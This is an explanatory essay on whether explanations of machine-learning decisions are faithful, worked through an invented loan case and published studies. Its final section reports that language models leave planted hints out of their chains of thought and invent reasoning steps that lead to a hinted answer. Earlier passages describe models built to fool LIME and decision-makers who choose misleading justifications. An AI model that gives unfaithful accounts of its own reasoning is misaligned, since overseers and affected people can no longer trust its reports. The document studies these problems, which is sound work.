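In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, from its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Researchers often conflate the two. The false explanation about the applicant's time in her job was plausible but not faithful, while a list of contributions from a large network might be faithful and still strike her as absurd. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for instance when a judge believes that it shows how a model reached its prediction about reoffending.

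Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make fewer mistakes, but they would learn nothing from the highlighting about how the system reached its answers.

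A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), treats plausibility as an aim of whoever gives the explanation and concludes that pursuing it is an ethical issue. This usefully corrects the habit of testing explanations by asking users whether they like them, though an explanation that nobody finds credible is also of little use.

If people can't judge faithfulness directly, researchers have to test it indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the existing tests. The first is that two models give the same outputs only if they reason the same way, so a faithful method should explain them identically. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar cases when it gives similar outputs. The third is that each input contributes independently of the others, so a tester can remove the inputs an explanation lists as important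 and see whether the output changes. The two do not endorse all three assumptions, and the third is false for the loan decision, because the applicant's income mattered only in combination with something else.

They conclude that researchers should ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of cases, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Any simplification of a model is wrong somewhere, as Rudin also argues, so someone can always find a counterexample. They would apply the same tests to models whose designers call them interpretable, since that claim also needs verifying, which takes one line of arithmetic for the loan formula.

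### Three measures that can disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) sets out three common measures of faithfulness. Let s(x) be the strength of the model's support for its decision, and let R be the set of inputs named in the explanation.

- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept). A low value is good, because it means that the named inputs are nearly enough to produce the decision.
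- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed). A high value is good, because it means that the decision depended on the named inputs.
- Infidelity = the average of [ φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)) ]² over many changes I to the inputs. Here φ·I is the change in support that the attribution φ predicts, and the rest is the change that actually happens. A low value is good.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because of her income. Let s be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval, and let "removing" an input mean replacing it with the average applicant's value. If her income is removed, she scores 36 and gets the loan, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible result. If everything except her income is removed, she scores 38 and also gets the loan, so sufficiency is 1, the worst possible result. Her low income was necessary for the refusal but not enough to cause it on its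 own.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that these measures can also rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They construct a model with four inputs and a support of 20, which drops by 12, 3, 2 or 1 depending on which input is removed. They compare three explanations on infidelity, which uses all the numbers in an explanation, and on the other two measures, which use only its two highest-ranked inputs.

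| Explanation (numbers for inputs 1 to 4) | Top two inputs | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A has the best infidelity, B the best sufficiency and C the best comprehensiveness, so an auditor could justify choosing any of the three as the most faithful. The example proves that the ranking can change with the metric, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly reports that researchers test faithfulness through different proxies, that their conclusions can vary with the task and the model, and that validating these tests remains an open problem.

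According to Shanklin and colleagues, the measures disagree because they rest on different choices, not because some are inaccurate. "Income was the reason" may mean that the decision depended on income, or that income alone would have produced it, and someone has to choose a meaning before anyone can test the claim. Someone also has to decide which altered cases to compare and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in a common form and find that the measures differ in exactly these choices. This explanation seems right for the loan, where nobody disputes the facts about the formula.

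### Choosing the reasons for a credit refusal

Shanklin and colleagues then ask whether a real use can settle the choices. They consider the notice that American lenders must send to refused applicants, listing the principal reasons for the refusal. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting these reasons. It groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then uses a Shapley calculation to divide the difference between the two among the factors, and names those with the largest shares.

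Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving her, partly to show her where she fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a strong profile, set at the 75th percentile of every input. If their argument is right, the refused applicant in the invented loan should be compared with the narrowly approved one, which makes the debt ratio the main reason.

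The argument narrows the choice of comparison but doesn't fully settle it. Someone with the applicant's debts and missed payment but an income of 50 is also at the threshold, and if the applicant is compared with her, income is the only reason for the refusal. An average over everyone near the threshold would at least give a single answer. The official commentary on the US rule mentions this average as one example of an acceptable comparison, but it also mentions the average over all applicants, which would make income the main reason for this refusal again.

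Factors that act jointly are harder to explain. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to a model's measure of risk, but neither adds anything alone. Past delinquency adds 3 on its own, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the 4 equally, giving credit history and credit use 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons names delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the risk by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the applicant's credit use were recorded wrongly, she would have no reason to check it.

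Naming the factor that would help an applicant most if it alone changed fails when a penalty applies to anyone with at least one of two problems. An applicant who has both would keep the penalty after solving either, so neither would appear among the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues offer no general rule for such cases. Instead, they ask whoever ranks the reasons to explain why the ranking suits the purpose of the notice. This is reasonable, but it leaves a lender a good deal of room.

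### When methods disagree with each other

Data scientists have noticed that popular methods give conflicting explanations of the same output. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Almost all the time, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements. They mostly did not mind if the scores differed, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, their order of importance and the direction of their effects.

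Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into six measures. The simplest, *feature agreement*, is the number of inputs that appear in both methods' top k, divided by k. *Rank agreement* counts only inputs that also hold the same position in both lists.

Even for the four-term loan formula, three standard methods each rank a different input first. A gradient method measures how much the score changes per unit of each input. The values are 0.5 for income, −0.6 for the debt ratio and −8 for the missed payment, so the missed payment ranks first, then the debt ratio, then income. SHAP, with the average applicant as the baseline, ranks income first, then the missed payment, then the debt ratio. For the top two inputs, these two rankings have a feature agreement of 0.5 and a rank agreement of 0. The third method multiplies each gradient by the applicant's own value, which gives +20 for income,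 −21 for the debt ratio and −8 for the missed payment, so the debt ratio ranks first.

Krishna and colleagues tested six explanation methods (LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients) on models trained on four datasets: risk labels for 4,937 defendants from the COMPAS data, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For a neural network on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings that ran in opposite directions for several defendants. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, which has 20 inputs, compared with 7 for COMPAS. On the news articles, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1. On the photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they ranked patches of the picture, with a correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when they ranked single pixels.

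They suspect that disagreement grows with the complexity of the model, since it was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Complexity is probably part of the reason, but the methods also measure different things. *InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that SHAP measures how much an input adds to the output, whereas gradients measure how sensitive the output is to small changes, and that much of the literature confuses the two. In the experiments on tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with an averaged version of itself, and the two methods that multiply by the input agreed with each other, but the two pairs disagreed strongly, as one would expect if they measure different things.

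Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the theory behind a method or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. People who choose by intuition are choosing the more plausible explanation, and plausibility does not show that an explanation is faithful. In their own work, 86 per cent of respondents either used a personal rule of thumb to resolve disagreements or had no way to resolve them, but this figure is based on only 14 people, so the true share could be quite different.

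One response to disagreement between explanation methods is to train models so that the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this and lets the developer control how much agreement to aim for. This may make a model easier to work with, but agreement does not imply faithfulness, since both explanations can be misleading.

### Pictures that ignore the model

A more basic test is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. A common kind of explanation in image recognition is the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that reflects that learning should change too.

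They ran the test in 17 stages on a large network for photographs, and also on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Maps made from plain gradients changed, as did those from GradCAM. Maps from Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network they scrambled. Results were mixed for two other methods. The outline of a bird was still visible in their maps after several stages, but the signs that show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer had become unrelated to the originals.

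In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network has learned no connection between a digit's shape and its name, and does no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit. These maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines in a picture without using any model. A person who sees the outline of a bird in a map may conclude that the network relied on the bird, when the outline comes from the photograph itself.

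*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that whether a method passes depends on the kind of pictures in the test. When the pictures contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to the scrambling, but that the result also depends on how the tester chooses the random weights. Researchers still use the check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image model, and the maps changed.

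So the 2018 result alone isn't enough reason to reject Guided BackProp. Judging maps by eye is still unreliable, because the persuasive outline appeared whether or not the network had learned anything. A map that passes the check by changing with the weights depends on the model in some way, but it could still highlight the wrong pixels.

### What the methods are still good for

These methods suit developers best, since developers can check what each explanation suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94 per cent of the messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion and come mostly from the message headers. The researchers could confirm the fault by counting words in the training data. "Posting"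 appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. Because the count confirmed the fault, it did not matter whether LIME's weights were exactly right.

In 2016, LIME could explain a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, fast enough for a developer to look at hundreds of cases. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and checking a model. Palikhe and colleagues report that explanation methods designed for smaller models often do not transfer directly to language models, so a developer should expect less help from them in finding problems.

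The methods can also support narrow statements to an affected person. Even with a black box, the lender could run the model again with an income of 50 thousand and truthfully tell the applicant that she would have been approved at that income. If it had calculated the contributions accurately, it could also tell her that her debt ratio lowered her score the most compared with a typical applicant who was only just approved. Shortening this to "we refused you because of your debts" would leave out the comparison that makes it true.

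## When an explanation is a rationalisation

An officer who tells the applicant "we refused you because of your debts", and leaves out the comparison that makes it true, has at least started from what the formula computed. Other explanations start from what the listener is likely to accept. An account of a decision is a rationalisation when it meets three conditions:

1. Someone offers it as the reason for the decision.
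2. They chose it because it is acceptable, either to the listener or to themselves.
3. They would have offered it even if something else had caused the decision.

The last condition is needed because a respectable reason can also be the real one. If the officer checks the table, finds that the missed payment made the difference and is relieved to have an ordinary reason to give, she is not rationalising, because she would have given a different reason if the table had shown one. The condition also allows a rationalisation to be true by luck, as when an officer blames low income for every refusal and is right about some applicants.

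Suppose a second lender's model refuses everyone with a certain postcode, and the lender writes to tell them their income is too low. A manager who knows about the postcode and signs the letters is lying as well as rationalising. A junior officer who has never seen the model may sincerely tell people that their income was the problem, because lenders usually care about income. The officer is rationalising but not lying, since only a lie requires the speaker to believe the statement is false.

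An honest error fails the second and third conditions. If an analyst tests the model carefully but misreads a column heading and reports "income" instead of "postcode", her report is just as false as the letter. But she was looking for the cause, and will correct the report when somebody points out the mistake.

A true simplification leaves out details but keeps what made the difference to the outcome. The Cardiff University blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of a driver who explains that he stalled because he forgot to press the clutch. His explanation leaves out nearly all the physics but is still correct.

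A justification gives a reason for a decision to stand, without claiming that the reason caused the decision. The second lender would be giving a justification, good or bad, if it wrote that people in the applicant's position tend to struggle with a loan of this size. The same sentence becomes a rationalisation when the lender presents it as the reason it refused her.

### Coming afterwards is not the fault

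People sometimes use "post-hoc" as if it meant "made up". Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) come close to doing so in *Justifiability and AI* when they call the output of LIME and SHAP a rationalisation. Their main reason is that the weights LIME finds for one refused applicant would not apply to the next.

This is a good reason not to apply one person's explanation to another. The explanation can still be true of the person it was made for, just as a hill has a slope where you are standing even if it gets steeper further up. LIME also fits its weights to the model's outputs, not to what people would find acceptable, so a wrong result is more like the analyst's honest error. A LIME explanation would become part of a rationalisation if a lender ran several methods, got different answers and sent the applicant whichever one sounded best.

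Cardiff University's post compares these methods with the ideal gas law, which ignores the size of molecules and the attraction between them. The law explains a gas's behaviour well only when those factors hardly matter. On this view, an explanation goes wrong when it omits something that affects which change would have produced a different outcome. That seems right, but it does not address Rudin's objection that the reader cannot tell when this has happened.

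An account can be a rationalisation even if it is written before the decision. The second lender could have drafted its "income too low" letter before anyone applied.

### Testing the letter

We can check the letter by changing the stated reason, holding everything else fixed and running the model again. Suppose the same applicant, with an income of 40 thousand, lives in the northern of two postcodes.

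| Income (thousands) | Postcode | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | North | Refused |
| 50 | North | Refused |
| 400 | North | Refused |
| 40 | South | Approved |

Raising the applicant's income tenfold doesn't change the decision, but changing her postcode reverses it, so the letter's explanation is false. An auditor can run this test without seeing inside the model, provided the lender lets the auditor try it on cases she chooses.

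This test shows whether the stated reason made a difference to the decision, but not why the lender gave that reason, so it cannot separate a rationalisation from an honest error. To tell them apart, the auditor can change the cause of the decision and see whether the explanation changes too. If a lender's model refuses some people for their debts and others for their postcode, and the lender sends them all the same letter about income, the real cause has no influence on what the lender tells people. Some of the letters might still be true if income also counts for a few applicants.

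### When inputs move together

The letter could look accurate to someone who had only the lender's records. For example, the records might cover 100 past applicants, 50 from each postcode, where people in the north are generally poorer.

| Postcode | Income under 45 | Income 45 or more | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 people | 10 people | All refused |
| South | 10 people | 40 people | All approved |

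The rule "refuse anyone who earns less than 45 thousand" matches 80 of the 100 decisions, although the model never uses income. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) gives an example similar to Rudin's: a model predicts reoffending from ethnicity, but its explanation cites age.

Changing one input at a time avoids this problem, but it can create cases far from the model's training data, where models can behave oddly. The northerner with an income of 400 thousand may be one such case. An auditor should therefore try modest changes as well as extreme ones.

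Changing the income figure in an applicant's file is also different from the applicant earning more. If she earned more, she might move south, and then the lender would approve her. "You would have got the loan if you had earned more" could then be true of what would have happened to her, but it would be false as a description of the model, which would still have refused her at her old address. The letter would be misleading either way, because she could get the loan by moving without earning more.

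A model can also pass the test too easily. Suppose most people in the northern postcode belong to one ethnic group. An auditor who adds ethnicity to the file and changes it will find that no decision changes, because the model does not use ethnicity. The refusals still fall mostly on that group. The auditor has shown that ethnicity is not an input, but has not shown that the lender treats the groups alike.

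As with the credit notices, changing one input at a time also fails when either of two problems is enough for a refusal. An auditor has to change both together to find out that both mattered.

### Stockings, detergents and faces

We can't rerun a loan officer's decision with the applicant's postcode changed. Psychologists instead vary a factor across different people, measure whether it affects their choices, and then ask them for their reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) contains the best-known collection of such studies.

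In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, and nobody mentioned its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, many with a worried look. A study of 378 people and four different nightgowns also found that people favoured items on the right. The psychologists had found this effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence people with the smell of the garments.

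In another study, researchers had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, learning the words raised the average share of students who gave the target answer (here "Tide") from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but almost none mentioned them as a reason for their answers. Instead, they gave explanations such as "My mother uses Tide". The increase from 10 to 20 per cent implies that about half of those who gave a target answer after learning the pairs would have given it anyway, so some of the explanations may well have been correct, but neither the students nor the experimenters could tell which.

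People also cited causes that had no detectable effect. A group of 152 students read a passage from a novel, but some were given a version without a description of a baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving they found the passage, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the passage's impact. When the other students saw the description afterwards, they predicted much the same effect.

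Nisbett and Wilson take this match as a sign that people explain their own judgements as an outsider would, using everyday theories about what usually causes what rather than a memory of the process. These explanations are right whenever the theory happens to fit. If Nisbett and Wilson are correct, a sincere person can meet all three conditions for rationalisation without noticing.

The evidence is suggestive but weaker than its reputation. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also acknowledge that their studies do not show that people could never report accurately. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) concludes that Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research was selective and that participants may have responded to cues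 about what the experimenters expected. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who rely on the stocking study have not identified what introspection should be expected to reveal. A shopper might know that one pair seemed nicer to her without knowing why.

The choice-blindness experiments of Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties. In one, as Peters describes it, participants looked at two photographs of faces and picked the more attractive. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants did not notice and sincerely explained a choice they had not made. In the stocking study, a stated reason might have been part of the cause, but it is hard to see how a feature found only in the rejected face could have caused the original choice.

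When participants chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended rather than the one they had originally preferred. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, people rated a policy statement, and some then received false feedback about which side they had taken. Many adopted the opinion falsely attributed to them, and a week later it had lasted especially well among those who had given reasons for it. The reasons people gave seem to have influenced their later choices, even though they had not caused the first one.

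### Are machines held to a higher standard?

If people often invent their reasons, it may seem unfair to demand more from a model. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque models probably overestimate how transparent people are. They want explanations of automated decisions to resemble the ones people give each other, which refer to beliefs and goals, and not to describe the "architectural innards" of the system. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument as two premises:

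1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.

Some research suggests that people judge human and AI decisions differently. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society, think people accept unexplained human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. An article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog favours keeping the human standard for decisions by public authorities, partly because an authority that has to explain an AI-supported decision in ordinary language, as it would any other, remains fully responsible for it.

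Hill rejects the second premise. He accepts that people and AI systems may be equally opaque, but says that the hidden processes in people are relatively stable, similar across people and safe, whereas those in AI systems change quickly and vary widely. A model might discriminate in ways no human would think of, and plausible explanations would help to hide this. He also has in mind the fear that a very capable system could destroy humanity while pursuing its instructions. Calling the human processes "safe" is generous, given how long some human decision-makers have discriminated. But he has a good point about familiarity, since an applicant who suspects a loan officer of prejudice has some idea of what to look for.

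Peters rejects the first premise. When a recruiter says she turned someone down for lack of experience, she commits herself to that reason. If she hires an equally inexperienced person the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. Because she expects this, she will tend to make her later decisions fit the reason she gave. Her explanation may have been inaccurate at first, but it becomes a more accurate guide to what she does. A program that explains a black box does not influence it in this way. If the program wrongly attributes a decision to age when the black box used ethnicity, the black box will keep using ethnicity until a person intervenes.

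The photograph experiments give this argument some support. Peters also argues, less convincingly, that people must usually live up to their stated reasons because others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. The refused loan applicant never sees the lender's other files, so the officer could be inconsistent for years without anyone complaining. Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent, and he knows of no study that directly compares how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

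Even if people and models were equally opaque, there would be a case for holding models to a higher standard, because an auditor can test a model in ways she cannot test a person. She can run the same application a thousand times, changing only the postcode, without the fatigue, memory of earlier tests or wish to impress that could affect a person's answers. A model also has no privacy to protect. One model may decide every application a lender receives, so a hidden fault in it would affect far more people than one officer's prejudice.

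The argument for equal standards is mostly about how detailed explanations should be, and it does not excuse false ones. In a later paper, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli says that an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals will often be enough to assess whether a decision is justified, provided the explanation can track the system's behaviour. He accepts that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary. Deciding what counts as tracking is difficult. Peters quotes him as asking for predictions significantly better than chance and no worse than those that human reasons allow. The explanation in the second lender's letter correctly predicts 80 of 100 past decisions, which is far better than chance. It fails only when income and postcode point to different decisions, so a standard based on prediction needs to include such cases.

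### Good reasons that caused nothing

Babic and colleagues think the whole search for causes is misdirected. They use a distinction from the philosophy of action between *motivating reasons*, which move someone to act, and *normative reasons*, which count in favour of the act whether or not they moved anyone. In their example, John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease, and he gives blood because he knows the donation service will test it. His wish to find out is his motivating reason. It explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting patients at risk.

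They argue that methods such as LIME are presented as giving motivating reasons but do not. They think people affected by a decision need a justification instead, which consists of normative reasons and can honestly be given after the decision. Their model is the appeal court, where a judge examines whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound and does not try to discover what the trial judge was thinking. She may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor is too sympathetic to the police, but she still reviews the opinion as written.

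A justification of this kind can fail, so it is not empty. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue for kidneys in which an algorithm places 50 unhealthy White patients in their fifties ahead of 50 healthy Black patients in their twenties. It is hard to think of a medical reason for that order. They consider one possible defence, that a coin toss decided every place, but doubt that chance is an acceptable way to allocate organs in ordinary circumstances.

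They give three reasons why a justification is worth having even if it did not cause the decision. It forces the decision-maker to state something that others can examine, gives people an occasion to reconsider, and treats the affected person as someone who is owed an answer. They also acknowledge that institutions may use justifications to placate people, and say this would be a poor reason to require them if it were the only benefit.

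For the second lender, a normative reason could settle whether this refusal should stand. If the applicant's debts are so high that any careful lender would have turned her down, refusing her may have been right, even though her debts played no part in the decision. But the model will also refuse her neighbour, who has no debts. Justifying one outcome does not justify the procedure that produced it, and we would need separate evidence to know whether the procedure works.

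In other cases, the complaint is about the cause itself. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant on appeal, however good the judge's written reasons were. Refusing people because of where they live, or because of the ethnicity their postcode reveals, seems more like the bribe than an ordinary difference in judicial temperament. If an applicant complains of discrimination, saying that somebody could have refused her for a better reason does not answer her complaint. So the appeal court comparison works best where people already trust that the hidden cause was at least permissible.

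Unlike most letters from lenders, a higher court's opinion in a common-law country also governs later cases, because its legal reasoning binds lower courts. The judge may have been moved by sympathy for one of the parties and found the legal argument afterwards. But once she has published it, lower courts have to apply it to people for whom she may have no sympathy. The argument then causes later decisions, much as the recruiter's stated reason comes to guide her later choices. Unlike the recruiter's reason, it can be enforced by other people.

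The second lender could give its letter some of the same value by promising that anyone it had refused for low income would get the loan if they came back with an income of 50 thousand, and by keeping that promise in both postcodes. The letter would still give a false reason for the first refusal, but the applicant could rely on the promise, and a court or regulator could hold the lender to it. Without that promise, she might spend two years raising her income and receive the same letter again.

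### Choosing the explanation that looks best

So far the second lender has used one crude letter. An institution with more skill and a reason to hide something could give each person a different explanation, chosen to survive some checking. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019) warn in *Transparency As Design Publicity* that post-hoc explanations may mislead the public about a model's normative features, which would include whether it is fair.

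In *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, Zhou and Joachims (2023) used records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, to test how many of 1,235 risk decisions an institution could defend with a short statement. The statement had to fit the defendant, support the decision and agree with past public records, and it could not mention race, sex or age. They ran the test for four ways of labelling people as high or low risk.

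| How the system labels people | Decisions with a checkable defence |
|---|---|
| Predictions of the COMPAS score | 91% |
| Perfect knowledge of who reoffended | 92% |
| Ranking by race | 88% |
| At random | 83% |

The random system has no reasons for its decisions, yet someone could give a checkable reason for five in six of them. For 68 per cent of the defendants, a suitable statement existed for *either* label. A defendant who verified the statement in her letter would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the system was accurate, racist or random.

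These results assume that each defendant sees only her own case. When Zhou and Joachims looked at many decisions together, the justifications often contradicted one another, but this did not reliably expose the dishonest ones. Honest explanations also contradict one another because they simplify. Zhou and Joachims found no obvious level of disagreement above which an auditor could infer bad faith.

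According to Zhou and Joachims, Aïvodji and colleagues had already shown in 2019 that someone can present an unfair model with a list of rules that looks fair and still appears faithful to the model. They also cite a 2020 study by Slack and colleagues, in which an adversarial model led LIME to attribute racist decisions to innocuous features. These studies show that such deception is possible, but they don't measure how often real institutions do it. Still, an explanation from a party with an interest in the outcome is weak evidence of fairness, even when it comes from a well-known method.

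Zhou and Joachims suggest that auditors rely less on the decision-maker's own justifications. Auditors could instead propose their own explanations and compare how well these fit the public record of decisions and outcomes. They can also measure how decisions affect different groups. In the invented records of the second lender, an auditor who ignored the letters and counted refusals by postcode would find 50 out of 50 in the north and none in the south.

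## When a language model explains its own decision

In the invented case so far, the decision and its explanation came from different sources. The formula refused the applicant and the officer told her why, or a black box refused her and LIME supplied the weights. Suppose the lender now pastes her application into a large language model and asks whether to approve the loan. The model returns both a refusal and a paragraph of reasons. The paragraph is a *self-explanation*, a language model's account of its own answer.

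Self-explanations are harder to judge than LIME's weights. A language model learns from human text that includes many accounts of why lenders turn people down, so it could write a sensible paragraph about debts whatever had caused the refusal. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* that such explanations are often plausible but may be unrelated to the computation behind the decision. However, the model explaining the decision also did that computation, so its explanation could draw on information that isn't available to LIME.

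### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each new token depends on the text before it. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that the model writes before its answer. If the model writes "one missed payment suggests a risk" and then "refuse", the first phrase is part of the input for the second and can help cause the refusal. If the lender asks for reasons only after getting the decision, the explanation the model then writes cannot have caused that decision. It can still be correct, just as a loan officer can correctly explain a refusal made the day before.

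But reasoning that comes first may still have no influence on the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation:

1. *Causal relevance*: the steps matter. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step was idle.
2. *Causal dependence*: the answer comes from the written steps and not from something else.
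3. *Completeness*: the steps disclose every critical cause of the answer.
4. *Soundness*: the steps meet the relevant standards of good reasoning, such as logic or law.

They illustrate the second condition with a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. The third side is 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", a model may work out the 13 correctly but copy the 32 without mentioning where it came from, so its reasoning would look like a calculation.

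The fourth condition seems out of place. Barez and colleagues admit that a model can reason badly, and an accurate record of bad reasoning is still faithful. If the lender's model refused the applicant because it misread 35 per cent as 53, a chain of thought showing the misreading would be the explanation she needed.

### Planted hints and a schoolbook sum

Early experiments changed the prompt in a way meant to sway the model's answer, then checked whether that influence appeared in the model's explanation. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the right answer always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for new questions too, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The pattern never appeared in the chains of thought, which gave detailed arguments for the wrong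 answers.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a simpler version of this test by adding a hint such as "the answer is C" to the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Other researchers have since cautioned that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

Another Anthropic team traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table of patterns such as "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, as taught in school. It left out the lookup table, much as people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments explained their own choices with everyday theories. The model gave this explanation after answering, but the team found a similar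 fault in a chain of thought. When given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4, the model worked backwards from 4 and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 that would lead to it.

Written steps can also contain mistakes that don't affect the answer. For example, a model might miscalculate the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then add "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides without correcting the earlier figure. Anyone who followed the steps literally would reach a different answer than the model did.

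Many researchers still rely on chains of thought as if they showed how a model works. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and it labelled 217 as basing a central method or safety claim on this assumption. The count was 14 out of 35 for papers on medical AI and 3 out of 13 for law and finance, though the law and finance sample is too small to mean much. All these counts depend on how the model interpreted excerpts.

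### Answers that come before the reasoning

The planted hints show that a chain of thought can leave out a cause of the model's answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for a more basic problem, that a model's answer may already be settled when it starts to write its reasoning. They call such reasoning "post-hoc" because it comes after the answer is settled inside the model, even though it comes before the written answer.

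The researchers asked five small models yes-or-no questions that required them to spot anachronisms, judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises, decide whether social behaviour was acceptable, or say whether a sentence about sport was plausible. They recorded each model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text, at the last token before the reasoning began. They averaged the activations separately for questions the model later answered "yes" and those it answered "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Then they measured how far the activations for new questions pointed in that direction.

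This simple measurement predicted the eventual answers very well on most tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored at least 0.988 for anachronisms and social behaviour and between 0.81 and 0.96 for sport. It scored lower for logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, which was also the task where written reasoning helped most. One model's accuracy on that task rose from 65 to 90 per cent when it could reason first, so the model was presumably working out some of those answers as it wrote.

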